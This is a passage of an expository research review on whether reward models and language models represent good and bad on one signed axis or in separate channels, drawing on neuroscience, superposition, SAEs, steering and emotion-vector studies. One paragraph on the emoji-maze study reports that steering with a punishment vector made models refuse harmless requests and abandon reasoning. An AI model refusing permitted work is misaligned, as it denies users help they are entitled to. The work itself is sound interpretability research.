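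Daw and colleagues point out that an earlier study by Zachry and colleagues found the opposite, with responses to cues growing in D2 neurons and staying stable in D1 neurons. In that study, mice had to act to get rewards or avoid shocks, and the researchers recorded with a different method in a somewhat different region. It is too early to conclude that D2 neurons learn little in general, but two channels with opposite effects on behaviour don't necessarily learn in mirror image.

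### Dopamine and serotonin

Some neuroscientists have proposed a second opponent pair in the same circuit, with dopamine promoting reward learning and serotonin restraining it. *Dopamine and serotonin inversely modulate D2 medium spiny neurons* (Cardozo Pinto, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that dopamine inhibited D2 neurons and serotonin excited them in slices of mouse striatum. When the researchers disabled one type of serotonin receptor in the D2 neurons of living mice, the mice developed a stronger preference for a place where they had received cocaine. Disabling it in D1 neurons had no such effect. *Dopamine gas pedal and serotonin brake team up to accelerate learning*, in The Transmitter, describes an earlier experiment in which mice learned a task less well when researchers either blunted dopamine neurons or stimulated serotonin neurons, and failed to learn it when they did both.

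*Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* (Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 68 studies of dopamine and 39 of serotonin that compared a drug or dietary manipulation with a placebo in healthy volunteers. Raising dopamine improved learning from reward or sensitivity to it by 0.26 standard deviations, with no clear effect on punishment. Raising serotonin improved learning from punishment or sensitivity to it by 0.32 standard deviations, with no clear effect on reward.

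If dopamine and serotonin were strict opponents, raising serotonin should have weakened responses to reward. But the pooled estimate of its effect on reward was close to zero (0.02), and both chemicals made people more willing to accept drawbacks such as delay for a larger reward. This looks more like two partly independent systems. The evidence isn't strong, though, because the dopamine result for reward depended on how the researchers classified low doses of some drugs, and the 95% confidence interval for serotonin's effect on reward (−0.33 to 0.36) doesn't rule out moderate suppression.

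## How to tell one axis from two channels in a trained model

A neuron's firing rate can't go below zero, so a cell that rests at 5 spikes a second can rise to 50 for something good but fall only to 0 for something bad. A second population that fires more for bad things is therefore useful to a brain, even if both populations represent one signed quantity. The activations passed between the layers of a language model or reward model can be negative, so a signed axis needs only one direction. The two populations in the amygdala and the striatum are therefore weak evidence that a reward model has two channels.

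Many networks use rectified units, or smoother versions of them, inside each layer. A layer that computes |v| could therefore contain a rectified pair even if the activations entering it represent v along a single signed axis.

### Two responses with the same score

Suppose response A has 3 units of good and 2 of bad, while response B has 1 of good and none of bad. A could be a thorough answer with a couple of mistakes, and B a short answer with no mistakes. If the reward head subtracts bad from good, both score 1, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred.

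On a signed axis, both responses have v = 1, so nothing computed from v can separate them. With two channels, A is (3, 2) and B is (1, 0), so their sums differ (5 and 1). A researcher could collect many responses of each type, project their activations onto the proposed good and bad directions, and check whether the projections separate the two groups. The groups would need to match in length and topic, because thorough answers tend to be longer and the projections might separate them by length instead.

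If the test succeeds, the network holds at least two quantities, which could be good and bad or valence and salience. Both pairs hold the same information, because valence is the difference v = G − D and salience is the sum s = G + D, so G = (s + v)/2 and D = (s − v)/2. Researchers therefore can't tell from the directions alone which description is better. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the activations between layers have no privileged set of axes, because one could apply an invertible linear transformation to them and undo it in the next layer's weights without changing the network's output. Researchers would have to check whether the rectified units that take these activations as input respond to good and bad or to valence and salience.

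Opponent channels would score A and B differently. With k = 1/2, A's good signal falls from 3 to 2 and its bad signal from 2 to 0.5, so A scores 1.5, higher than B. More generally, small faults would lower the score of a good answer less than that of a neutral one. One unit of bad lowers a neutral reply's score by 1, but lowers the score of a reply with 3 units of good by only 0.5. Independent channels with a linear head would lower both scores by 1. This pattern would suggest suppression but not prove it, since a network with a signed axis could also give small faults less weight when it computes v.

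### Four tests

Looking inside the network gives stronger tests. Researchers usually report the angle between two directions as its cosine, the dot product of the directions divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The table assumes that later layers ignore negative values in either the good or the bad channel.

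| Arrangement | Cosine of "good" and "bad" | Rude but correct solution | Remove the "bad" direction | Subtract "good" from a neutral reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed axis | −1 | Same as "Noted." | Merits and faults both stop counting | Score falls |
| Independent channels | Near 0 | Both signals at full strength | Only faults stop counting | No effect |
| Opponent channels | Near 0 or negative | Both signals weakened | Faults stop counting and the good signal recovers | No effect |
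| No general code | Depends on the merits and faults chosen | Correctness and insult both high | One kind of fault stops counting | At most, one kind of merit changes |

Good and bad can have opposite effects on the score without having opposite directions. If the direction for good is (1, 0), the direction for bad is (0, 1) and the head's weights are (1, −1), good adds 1 to the score and bad subtracts 1, but the directions are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Two unrelated directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions also have a cosine near 0, typically within about 0.02.

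Opponent channels are harder to recognise from the angle between the good and bad directions. If their signals can't go below zero, purely good and purely bad texts give a right angle, as they do with independent channels. If the signals have a resting level and can fall below it, as firing rates can, a good text raises the good signal by 1 and lowers the bad one by k, and a bad text does the reverse. The directions are then (1, −k) and (−k, 1), with a cosine of −2k/(1 + k²), which is −0.8 for k = 1/2 and −1 for k = 1.

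To remove a direction a of length 1, researchers replace the activations h with h − (h · a)a. Using −a gives the same result, so on a signed axis, removing "bad" also removes "good". With independent channels, removing the bad channel would raise the insult in the earlier example from −3 to 0 and leave the correct solution at 3. With opponent channels, removing the bad signal before it suppresses the good one would also restore the good signal of the rude but correct solution from 1.5 to 3.

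Radwan (2026, *Nine Emotion Centroids*) removed a valence direction from three language models (not reward models), which lowered their accuracy at classifying sentence sentiment by 5.5 to 37.2 percentage points. Removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points on average. The valence direction clearly matters, but a signed axis and two channels both predict this result. If the good and bad directions were at right angles, removing the direction that runs from one to the other would change the components along them, G and D, to (G + D)/2 each, so the difference between them would disappear. To tell the two arrangements apart, researchers need to estimate the good and bad directions separately, remove one at a time, and report the effects on positive and negative texts separately.

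Steering has to happen well before the reward head. Adding a vector just before a linear head changes every response's score by the same amount, and subtracting it changes the score by the opposite amount, whatever the vector represents. If the vector is added earlier, the rectified units that follow can make the two effects unequal. If good has its own channel, adding the vector for good to a neutral reply should raise the score, but subtracting it should do nothing because the reply has no good to remove.

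A failure to steer is weak evidence, though. Radwan could steer Llama and Mistral language models by adding the valence direction, but not Qwen or Gemma models, even though the direction predicted sentiment in them too. An asymmetry is more convincing if the same method works in both directions on some other property of the same model.

For each of these tests, researchers also need to try the direction on a different kind of text, such as letters of condolence, to show that it is general. A network with no general code for approval and disapproval could still represent correct and incorrect mathematics in exactly opposite directions, because correctness itself could be a signed feature.

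The depth at which good and bad appear might also help distinguish one axis from two channels. If a network computes one signed quantity, its positive and negative values should become available at the same layer. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) measured how early 50 positive and 87 negative emotion words became readable from the activations of language models. Positive words became readable first in four of six model conditions, but in two 27-billion-parameter models they led by only one or two layers. An earlier study by Venkatesh found the reverse order, with negative valence in early layers and positive valence in later ones. An order that changes between studies only weakly supports a general division into two channels. Some words' meanings might also become readable in earlier layers for reasons unrelated to valence.

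### Opposite features on one direction

Networks can also put two separate features on a single line to save space. Elhage and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied this in very small networks, neither language models nor reward models, that had to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it. The simplest case has two features, x₁ and x₂, and one dimension. The network can store one feature and ignore the other, or store both in opposite directions:

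h = x₁ − x₂  
rebuilt x₁ = max(h, 0)  
rebuilt x₂ = max(−h, 0)

This works perfectly when only one feature is present. If both features equal 1, h is 0 and the network rebuilds neither. Response A, with good = 3 and bad = 2, becomes h = 1, and the network rebuilds it as good = 1 and bad = 0, which are the values for response B.

Representing two features as opposite directions on one axis is worthwhile if they seldom occur together. When 400 features had to share 30 dimensions, the networks arranged features in opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsity (how rarely each feature was present). In other experiments, the networks put features that never occurred together in opposite directions, and put features that always occurred together at right angles if there were enough dimensions.

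By this logic, a network that often sees good and bad together and has to remember both should give them separate directions. But a reward model doesn't have to remember both. The small networks lost accuracy when they confused A with B, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't penalize this confusion, because the two responses should score the same. Any pressure to distinguish them probably comes from the original language model's training, since a thorough answer with mistakes and a short faultless one are likely to be followed by different words.

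Later work found a less simple pattern in real text. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) first trained similar small networks on 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a circle, like the months of the year. With 6 to 10 dimensions, the networks formed opposite pairs. With fewer dimensions, they arranged the features in a circle, and with 12, each feature got its own direction. The researchers then trained networks on records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia. Under strong compression, or when training penalised large weights, words that often occurred together got similar directions, so "December" helped the network rebuild "Christmas".

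Praise and complaint often occur together too, for example in product reviews, so their directions in a language model might have a positive cosine. None of the four arrangements predicts this by itself. Opposite directions are also ambiguous, because they could come from one signed quantity or from two features that the network packed onto one line. If the network packed two features, it has still lost the difference between A and B, so for scoring it has a signed axis.

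### Vectors that come out opposite by construction

Some common ways of measuring directions partly determine the answer in advance. Suppose researchers have only good and bad texts, with average activations m_good and m_bad, and compute a difference-in-means vector for each group. The good vector is m_good − m_bad and the bad vector is m_bad − m_good, so their cosine is exactly −1. This holds for any network and any two groups of texts, such as texts about cats and texts about trains.

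Adding neutral texts helps, but the cosine between the good and bad vectors then depends on which average the researchers subtract. Suppose the averages for good, bad and neutral texts are equally far from one another, at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If the researchers subtract the average of the other two conditions, the good vector is (1, −½, −½) and the bad one is (−½, 1, −½), so the cosine is −0.5 (a dot product of −0.75 divided by a squared length of 1.5). If they subtract the neutral average instead, the vectors are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), and the cosine is +0.5. Neither cosine is evidence about good and bad in particular, because swapping the labels of the three conditions would leave both values unchanged.

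| Positions of the three averages | Cosine after subtracting the average of the other two | Cosine after subtracting neutral |
|---|---|---|
| On one line, neutral in the middle | −1 | −1 |
| Good and bad at right angles, seen from neutral | −0.8 | 0 |
| All equally far apart | −0.5 | +0.5 |

If each condition's vector is computed by subtracting the average of the other two conditions, even two perfectly separate channels look strongly opposed. The choice of baseline therefore matters for *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, which compares vectors for rewarded and punished moves in a maze.

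Subtracting the neutral average is usually better, but anything that distinguishes the neutral texts from both other groups enters both vectors and raises their cosine. *Under Pressure* (2026), a study of small language models, measured the effects of several emotional framings of a prompt relative to a calm one. The vectors for approval and urgency, two quite different framings, had a cosine of 0.957. If both were equally far from calm, they would be about 3.4 times as far from calm as from each other. They might share something like arousal, or the calm prompts might be unusual. Researchers can check by repeating the measurement with several kinds of neutral text. They can also use different neutral samples for the good and bad vectors, so that random error in one neutral average doesn't affect both.

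Radwan avoided the two-group problem by using nine categories: four positive emotions, four negative ones and neutral. Radwan took the valence direction to be the line along which the nine category averages spread out most. This method can find something other than valence. When Radwan applied it to recordings of people's brain activity, joy and fear fell on the same side, as they would on an arousal axis.

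Even when the method finds valence, it doesn't establish a signed axis. Suppose two separate channels place the four positive emotions at (1, 0), the four negative ones at (0, 1) and neutral at (0, 0). The line of greatest spread still runs from negative to positive and accounts for 90% of the variation. A single direction can therefore predict sentiment very well in a network that has two channels.

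### One axis that becomes two sparse features

When an ordinary SAE splits a signed axis into two rectified features, you can tell from their decoder directions, which are the directions they add to the rebuilt activations. If these are a and −a, features with strengths p and n contribute pa − na = (p − n)a, which always lies on one line. If the decoder directions are at right angles, the features can move the activations anywhere in a quarter of a plane.

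Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived the best SAE for data that vary along one line. If more than half the data are at the lowest value, one feature is enough. Otherwise the best SAE has two features with exactly opposite decoder directions. Valence has neutral text in the middle and positive and negative text on either side, so an SAE should normally split a single signed axis into such a pair.

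Such pairs do occur in language models. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that were active on more than 10% of tokens. For each one, they looked for a partner whose encoder direction (which the SAE uses to detect the feature) and decoder direction were both nearly opposite to its own. They multiplied the two cosines, so cosines of −0.95 and −0.96 would give a score of 0.91. Most of these features in Gemma 2 2B scored above 0.9, and GPT-2 showed the same trend. Dorrell notes that the pairs disappear when the SAE allows negative values, so one could test any "good" and "bad" features by training a signed SAE, such as the one built by Zhu and colleagues, to see whether they merge into one.

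A cosine near −1 shows that two features point in opposite directions along the same line, but that line may have nothing to do with valence. For example, one pair that Sun and colleagues found separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

A cosine near 0 between a good feature and a bad one does not rule out a shared axis, because SAE features tend to be specific. Suppose a feature for elegant code has the decoder direction a + 3c₁ and a feature for insults has −a + 3c₂, where a is a shared valence axis and c₁ and c₂ are specific to code and insults. If all three vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the cosine between the features is only −0.1, even though both contain the axis with opposite signs. Averaging many features would make the axis easier to detect. Over 100 good features with unrelated content,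 the content-specific part would shrink from length 3 to about 0.3. If the same were true of 100 bad features, the cosine between the two averages would be about −0.92, whereas it would stay near 0 if there were no shared axis.

### Sorting features by their effect on the score

Researchers have to choose the good and bad features for that average without using the reward head. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of rectified SAE features. They sorted the features into positive and negative groups by whether their activity correlated with human preferences. Sorting features this way helps explain a score, but almost any set of features will produce two such groups. If 1,000 features had random weights, about 500 would raise the score and 500 would lower it.

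The sign of a feature's weight can also depend on how someone describes the feature. Suppose a reward model subtracts 1 point for each error, up to 5 errors. If it instead added 1 point for each error avoided (5 minus the number made), every score would rise by 5 and its preferences would stay the same. A reward model with ten negative features could therefore be redescribed as one with ten positive features without any change in its behaviour.

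Sorting features by whether they raise or lower the score can make even random directions look like a signed axis. If we sort 20,000 random directions in a 2,048-dimensional space this way, every direction that raises the score leans slightly towards the head's weight vector w, and every direction that lowers it leans slightly away. Averaging each group preserves this lean but cancels most of everything else, so the two averages have a cosine of about −0.76. To avoid this, researchers could have people label features as good or bad from the texts that activate them, without seeing the weights, and only then compare the directions.

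## Positive and negative sentiment in language models

Researchers have tried several of these measurements on sentiment, which is how positive or negative a text is. All the models in this section are language models, not reward models. Sentiment also differs from approval, since a condolence letter can be full of sad words and still be good. But reward models start out as language models, so preference training could reuse whatever axis or channels they already have for sentiment.

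### From one neuron to one direction

OpenAI researchers trained a recurrent network, an older kind of language model, to predict product reviews one byte at a time. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) describes a single unit in the network that tracked sentiment and influenced the reviews the network wrote. Units in such a network can take positive or negative values, so this "sentiment neuron" could represent both praise and complaint.

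In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for something similar in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models with a more modern design. They wrote film reviews from a template, each with two positive words or two negative ones. Five ways of estimating a sentiment direction, including a difference in means, gave similar directions, with cosines of 0.73 to 0.99 in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2. On ordinary web text, words at one end of the direction were mostly positive, those at the other end mostly negative, and those in the middle mostly neutral. Context could also shift a word along the direction. In "Don't doubt it", the word "doubt" moved from the negative side to the positive side by the tenth layer.

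To test whether the models used this direction, the researchers swapped only the component along it between positive and negative phrases from real film reviews. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the swap reversed the model's classification 53.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. In a larger Pythia model, removing the direction from every token at every layer reduced accuracy from 100% to 62% on reviews the model had classified correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

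Removing other directions has much less effect. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) estimated directions for eight emotions in two small Qwen models. A classifier given only a text's position on these directions labeled tweets as positive or negative with 89% accuracy for one model and 91% for the other. But removing all eight directions at one layer reduced the models' accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than random removals of matched size did. On film reviews, the extra loss was under 0.7 points and not statistically significant. Tigges and colleagues had searched for the direction that most affected the output and removed it at every layer, which probably explains much of the difference.

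Their results do not establish a signed axis, either. Swapping two or three dimensions reversed fewer verdicts (49% and 39%) than swapping one, but extra dimensions would also be unnecessary if there were two separate channels. If positive reviews are at (1, 0) and negative ones at (0, 1), swapping the component along the line between them already turns each into the other.

Tigges and colleagues also found a direction for emotionally loaded words, whether positive or negative, which is close to salience. They call the distinction between one signed direction and two separate ones "not well-defined", because valence and salience together hold the same information as good and bad. That is true of the directions, but texts that mix good and bad can still show whether a model represents them separately. Their film template didn't test this, because it never put a positive word next to a negative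 one.

Another of their experiments included both positive and negative sentiment. The larger Pythia model read short stories in which one person loved parties and another hated them, then had to predict how one of them would feel about a gala. The model stored part of the information about these feelings at the commas after the relevant phrases. Swapping the information at the commas weakened the model's answer by 37%, about as much as swapping it at the words before them (38%).

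So a language model can represent positive and negative sentiment separately on a single signed axis by storing them at different tokens. A reward model could do the same with an answer's merits and faults until it combines them at the last token, where the reward head computes the reward. Averaging activations over the whole answer would hide this, because the positive and negative values would cancel.

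### Emotion vectors

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew et al., 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) describes how the Anthropic researchers made a vector for each emotion. Claude wrote 205,200 short stories, 12 for each emotion on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged Claude's activations over each story from the 50th token onward, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. They took the average for each emotion, subtracted the average over all 171, and removed the main directions along which activations on neutral dialogues varied.

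The first principal component of these vectors accounted for about 27% of their variance and had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of valence, or how pleasant each emotion is. The second accounted for about 14% and had a correlation of 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Valence is therefore the largest single pattern, but nearly three quarters of the variance lies along other components.

These emotion vectors can't show whether a model encodes positive and negative sentiment along one axis or in two separate channels. Measuring each emotion against the average emotion, instead of against neutral text, makes even separate channels look opposed.

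The valence pattern also appears in models other than Claude. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of up to 0.83 in Gemma 4 E4B and 0.76 in Apertus 8B. These are the highest values from many layers, so a comparison with Claude slightly favors these two models. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.72 in Gemma 2 27B before any training as a chatbot. Even the model's word vectors, which it looks up before the first layer runs, gave a correlation of 0.48. A reward model built on such a network would have a good deal of information about valence before it was trained on any preference data.

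### From valence to choices

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the vectors with Claude's preferences. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (Hong, 2026) gives their results alongside a reproduction in Llama 3.1 8B. The model chose between pairs of 64 activities, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings. In Claude, activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more tended to have lower ones (−0.74). Steering with the blissful vector while Claude read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with the hostile vector lowered it by 303. Under the usual Elo formula, an activity with a 212-point lead would be chosen about 77% of the time.

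The different sizes of these two effects don't suggest separate systems, because bliss and hostility may differ in intensity. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that predicted higher ratings also tended to raise ratings when used for steering (a correlation of 0.85).

In Llama, the corresponding correlation was −0.96. Positive vectors still predicted that the model would like an activity, but adding them lowered ratings on average. Hong explains that they raised the ratings of helpful and engaging activities but lowered those of unsafe and unpleasant ones by much more. A positive vector therefore doesn't raise the value of everything the model considers, and a direction that predicts preferences well can still have unexpected effects when researchers add it.

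Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether valence affects choices even when it leaves no trace in the text. A model wrote about two imaginary zones with meaningless names. They had the model process this text again, adding a valence vector only during the passages about one zone, then turned the steering off and asked the model to choose a zone. The text was the same in every condition, so only the model's stored activations could carry the effect. Five of the seven models were more likely to choose a zone if the steering during its passages had been more positive.

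In one model, OLMo 2 32B, the effect was nearly absent before chat training and emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation. This method trains a chatbot on preferred and rejected responses using the Bradley-Terry loss, without a separate reward model. So learning from preferences can link valence to choice, though it may do so differently in a reward model, which outputs a score.

Berg and Kaiser also gave OLMo tools for controlling its own steering. It regularly removed negative steering but did not tend to add positive steering. Separate systems for avoiding bad states and seeking good ones could produce this pattern. A single axis could also produce it if the model acts only when the value on that axis falls below some acceptable level.

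### Good news and bad news at different depths

*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) makes the most direct argument for separate processing. Venkatesh studied three chat models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using 100 pairs of prompts for good news and 100 for bad news, with a shared neutral version. For example, a person has just been accepted into a PhD program, rejected from it, or sent an email about it.

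Venkatesh used a technique called activation patching. Venkatesh ran each model on the good or bad news and saved its activations, then ran it on the neutral prompt with the activations at one layer replaced by the saved ones, and measured how much this changed the likely reply. The effects were largest 53 to 66% of the way through the network for good news and 14 to 27% of the way through for bad news. Venkatesh concludes that positive and negative valence are "distinct computational processes" rather than two ends of one axis.

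This is hard to accept as it stands because of how the reply was measured. Venkatesh's score was the average log-probability of words such as "congratulations" and "happy" minus that of six supposedly negative words: "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received" and "sorry". Only "sorry" is clearly negative. Bad news could lower this score just by making the positive words less likely, without the model representing anything as bad. Venkatesh tried two other lists of negative words, with entries such as "unfortunately" and "failed", and bad news still lowered the score. But this check covered only the overall scores, not the depth of the peaks.

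The choice of peak layer may be a bigger problem. Venkatesh defines the effect of a patch as the change in score and picks the layer with the maximum effect. This works for good news, which raises the score. But because bad news lowers the score, the maximum signed change would be at the layer where patching does least. The table illustrates this possibility with made-up numbers.

| Depth of the patched layer | Change from good news | Change from bad news |
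|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 30% | 1 | −1 |
| 60% | 3 | −3 |
| 90% | 2 | −2 |

In this example, good and bad news have mirror-image effects, as expected from a signed axis, and both effects are strongest at 60% depth. But the signed maximum for bad news is −0.1, at 10% depth. Using signed maxima to locate the peaks would therefore make a model with one axis seem to process bad news early and good news late.

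Venkatesh may not have made this mistake. The paper mentions no absolute value in its rule for choosing the layer, but it calls the size of the peak a "magnitude". Prompts with larger recorded peaks for bad news tended to lower the score more overall (rank correlations of −0.49 to −0.68), which fits absolute values better.

The steering results point the other way. When Venkatesh added a bad-news vector from the supposed peak layer to neutral prompts, it had a weak effect in the two Qwen models and a strong but reversed effect in Llama. That would make sense if these layers had little to do with bad news. The difference in depth also appeared for each topic of news (study, work and personal life), though less clearly for work. This consistency isn't evidence either way, because a signed maximum would produce the same pattern for every topic.

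Steering with the good-news vector gives modest evidence for a signed axis. Venkatesh made this vector by subtracting activations for neutral prompts from those for good news, so it should mostly avoid any separate channel for bad. Adding the vector raised the score for 92 to 100% of neutral prompts, and subtracting it lowered the score for 70 to 84%. Subtracting it should have done little if good had its own rectified channel. However, the lower scores may again mean only that the models were less inclined to congratulate anyone.

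*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, October 2026) found nearly the opposite order with a different measure. Hollowell projected emotion vectors from every layer of six Gemma 2 models onto the models' output vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. If the word "happy" ranks near the top for the "happy" vector, the emotion is readable at that layer.

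After the first layer of the four smaller models, the median rank was between 1,000 and 1,900 for positive words and between 6,700 and 11,300 for negative ones. Positive words were still ahead when Hollowell controlled for how common the words were. In the two largest models, neither group was readable after the first layer. By the last layer of all six models, negative words were slightly ahead, with medians of 13 to 25 compared with 18 to 42 for positive words.

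These results make a general rule that language models process bad before good less plausible. They don't refute Venkatesh's results, because a word can be readable at a layer without affecting the reply. Valence as a whole also appears at different depths in different models. In the experiments of van der Ben and colleagues, it was strongest 38% of the way through Gemma 4 E4B, while in Apertus 8B it was almost absent until about halfway. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found that emotions were easiest to read halfway through a Llama model and three quarters of the way through a Qwen model.

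### What a difference in depth could show

If better experiments confirmed that good and bad news peak at different depths, the network would probably have separate early steps for detecting them, but it could still combine the results on one axis. Each layer adds its output to the activations it receives, so an early layer could add −3 along some direction in response to "rejected", and a later layer could add +3 along the same direction in response to "accepted". The layers after that would receive one signed quantity. A reward model that worked this way would detect merits and faults separately but represent them on one signed axis by the time the reward head computes the score.

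A single layer can compute two separate signals, so finding positive and negative sentiment in the same layer wouldn't prove that they share one axis.

Depth may also reflect how hard a text is to understand. "Rejected" sounds bad in almost any context, but one of Venkatesh's bad-news prompts is about a biopsy that "came back positive", a phrase that is bad news only in context. A fair comparison would match good and bad news for how much context they need, and would include prompts that contain both. Running this comparison on a reward model would also avoid having to choose positive and negative words, because the change in reward score measures how much each patch raises or lowers the model's evaluation.

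## Rewarded and punished moves in an emoji maze

Film reviews, emotional stories and bad news all contain words that already sound good or bad, so it's hard to tell whether a direction found using them represents the words or something more general. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, tried to avoid this problem by training language models in an emoji maze where only the reward made one tile better than another.

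In the main version, the triangular ruler emoji (Gold) brought a positive reward, the card index (Mold) brought a negative one, and the receipt (Path) was neutral. At each step the model chose one of four directions, and reinforcement learning made the choices that led to reward more likely.

These models are policies, not reward models. They choose actions and receive rewards for them. The maze fixed the value of each tile, so no network had to learn to judge the moves. In RLHF, the chatbot is the policy and the reward model supplies its rewards.

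### What the two vectors do

After training, the researchers took the average activation over choices that led to Gold and subtracted the average for the other two kinds of tile. They did the same for Mold. The two resulting vectors pointed in almost opposite directions.

Han and colleagues then tested the vectors on tasks unrelated to the maze. When they projected the punishment vector onto the model's output vocabulary, it favored words for failure and impossibility. It also aligned with the model's vectors for negative emotions, while the reward vector aligned with those for positive ones. Vectors made the same way before maze training barely separated the two groups of emotions.

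Steering with the punishment vector made models describe their own state more negatively, express less confidence and refuse more requests, including harmless ones. They also backtracked excessively, abandoning lines of reasoning. The reward vector had the opposite effects.

The axis also tracked success on ordinary questions. On mathematics problems and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the reward vector was more active when the model answered correctly, and the punishment vector was more active when it answered incorrectly. This held among answers the model gave with similar confidence, so the axis doesn't just measure confidence.

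Adding vectors from a maze-trained model to the original model, before any maze training, produced the same changes in sentiment, backtracking, confidence and refusal. The original model's activations along the axis didn't distinguish good moves in the maze from bad ones, which makes sense because it had no way of knowing which tiles were good. The effects also appeared in models trained only to predict text, without any chat training. Maze training therefore seems to have connected the tiles to a direction that the models already had.

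Han and colleagues call this direction a functional welfare axis. They use "functional welfare" to mean how well or badly things are going for a system relative to its goals, as shown by its behavior. They don't claim that the models experience anything.

These results are good evidence against the "no general code" arrangement in language models. If the models had learned only particular features from the maze, such as "this move leads to a ruler", we would not expect the resulting vector to affect refusals or track correct answers in mathematics.

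The connection between the tiles and the axis may not extend far beyond the maze, though. Some of the sentiment questions tested whether training had made models more positive about the rewarded emoji in general. The answers were unclear, and Han regards this as a null result.

### Controls

A ruler emoji might suggest precision or correctness even without any reward, so the most important control changed which emoji the maze rewarded and which it punished. The effects followed the reward, not the emoji. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs*, a later discussion of the study, still describes the maze as "(mostly)" neutral.

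The effects also held across model families, model sizes and reinforcement learning algorithms, and in models with and without instruction training. They were similar whether the researchers updated all of a model's weights or used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

In another control, the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The effects largely persisted, so the axis doesn't depend on receiving rewards and punishments during training. It may instead reflect whether a move fits what the model has learned to do.

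This makes the study somewhat more relevant to reward models, which don't receive rewards either and could inherit the axis from the language models they start from. But a reward model judges text that something else wrote, and an estimate of the model's own performance might not respond to another system's mistakes, or might respond differently. Researchers could test this by taking the maze vectors from a language model, projecting onto them the activations of a reward model built on the same network, and checking whether preferred responses score higher than rejected ones.

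### A triangle, not a line

The method favors nearly opposite vectors, so they are weaker evidence for a signed axis than they look. Each vector's baseline included the tile at the other extreme, which makes even separate channels look opposed. A reader raised this issue with Han and suggested centering all three averages on their common mean.

That check can't settle the matter. If G, M and P are the average activations for Gold, Mold and Path, the original reward vector is

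G − (M + P)/2 = 1.5 × (G − (G + M + P)/3)

The vector on the right is the centered vector multiplied by 1.5. The same is true of the punishment vector, so centering doesn't change the cosine between them.

Han also reported that the vectors were still antiparallel after subtracting only the neutral average, which is a more informative check. Han added that the neutral average lies between the other two, but that the three form "more of a triangle than a straight line".

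We can see which cosines a triangle allows by placing Gold at (1, 0), Mold at (−1, 0) and the neutral tile at (0, h), where h is its distance from the line through Gold and Mold. Subtracting the neutral average gives the vectors (1, −h) and (−1, −h), whose cosine is (h² − 1)/(h² + 1). The table compares this cosine with the one from the original method.

| Distance of neutral from the line (h) | Original method | Subtracting neutral alone |
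|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1/3 | −0.98 | −0.80 |
| 2/3 | −0.91 | −0.38 |
| 1 | −0.80 | 0 |

If the two channels were independent and at right angles, subtracting only the neutral average would give a cosine of 0, however strong each signal was. Han's check therefore counts against that arrangement, but it doesn't rule out opponent channels. If each signal has a resting level and suppresses the other at half strength, the three averages form exactly the triangle in the second row, with a cosine of −0.8.

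A signed axis could also produce a triangle if the network has a separate direction for salience. Reaching Gold or Mold matters to the outcome, while reaching a neutral tile doesn't, so Gold and Mold would share a salience component that the neutral tile lacks. The triangle could also arise simply because the receipt emoji is unlike the other two. Swapping the ruler and the card index wouldn't remove that difference, because the receipt would still be the neutral tile.

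A tile that gave an equal reward and punishment at the same time would help distinguish these explanations. If the network combines the two into one signed value, and its salience signal reflects only the size of that value, reward and punishment would cancel and the tile would be at (0, h), like a neutral tile. If the network keeps good and bad separate and their effects on the activations add up, the tile would be at (0, −h), on the other side of the line between Gold and Mold.

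The steering results don't show whether good and bad have separate channels. Suppose they do, with Gold at (1, 0), Mold at (0, 1) and neutral at (0, 0). The original method then gives a punishment vector of (−½, 1), which strengthens the bad signal and weakens the good one. The reward vector, (1, −½), does the reverse. Steering with these vectors could therefore produce mirror-image behavior even with separate channels. Vectors made by subtracting only the neutral average would be a fairer test, especially if the researchers also removed each one separately.

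It is also unclear how finely the axis is graded. A signed axis for value should place a large reward further out than a small one, and some cells in the monkey amygdala showed this kind of grading. The same reader asked whether the vectors tracked the total reward of a run through the maze. Han expected them to separate high-reward runs from low-reward ones but hadn't yet tested this.

### Registering failure and reacting to it

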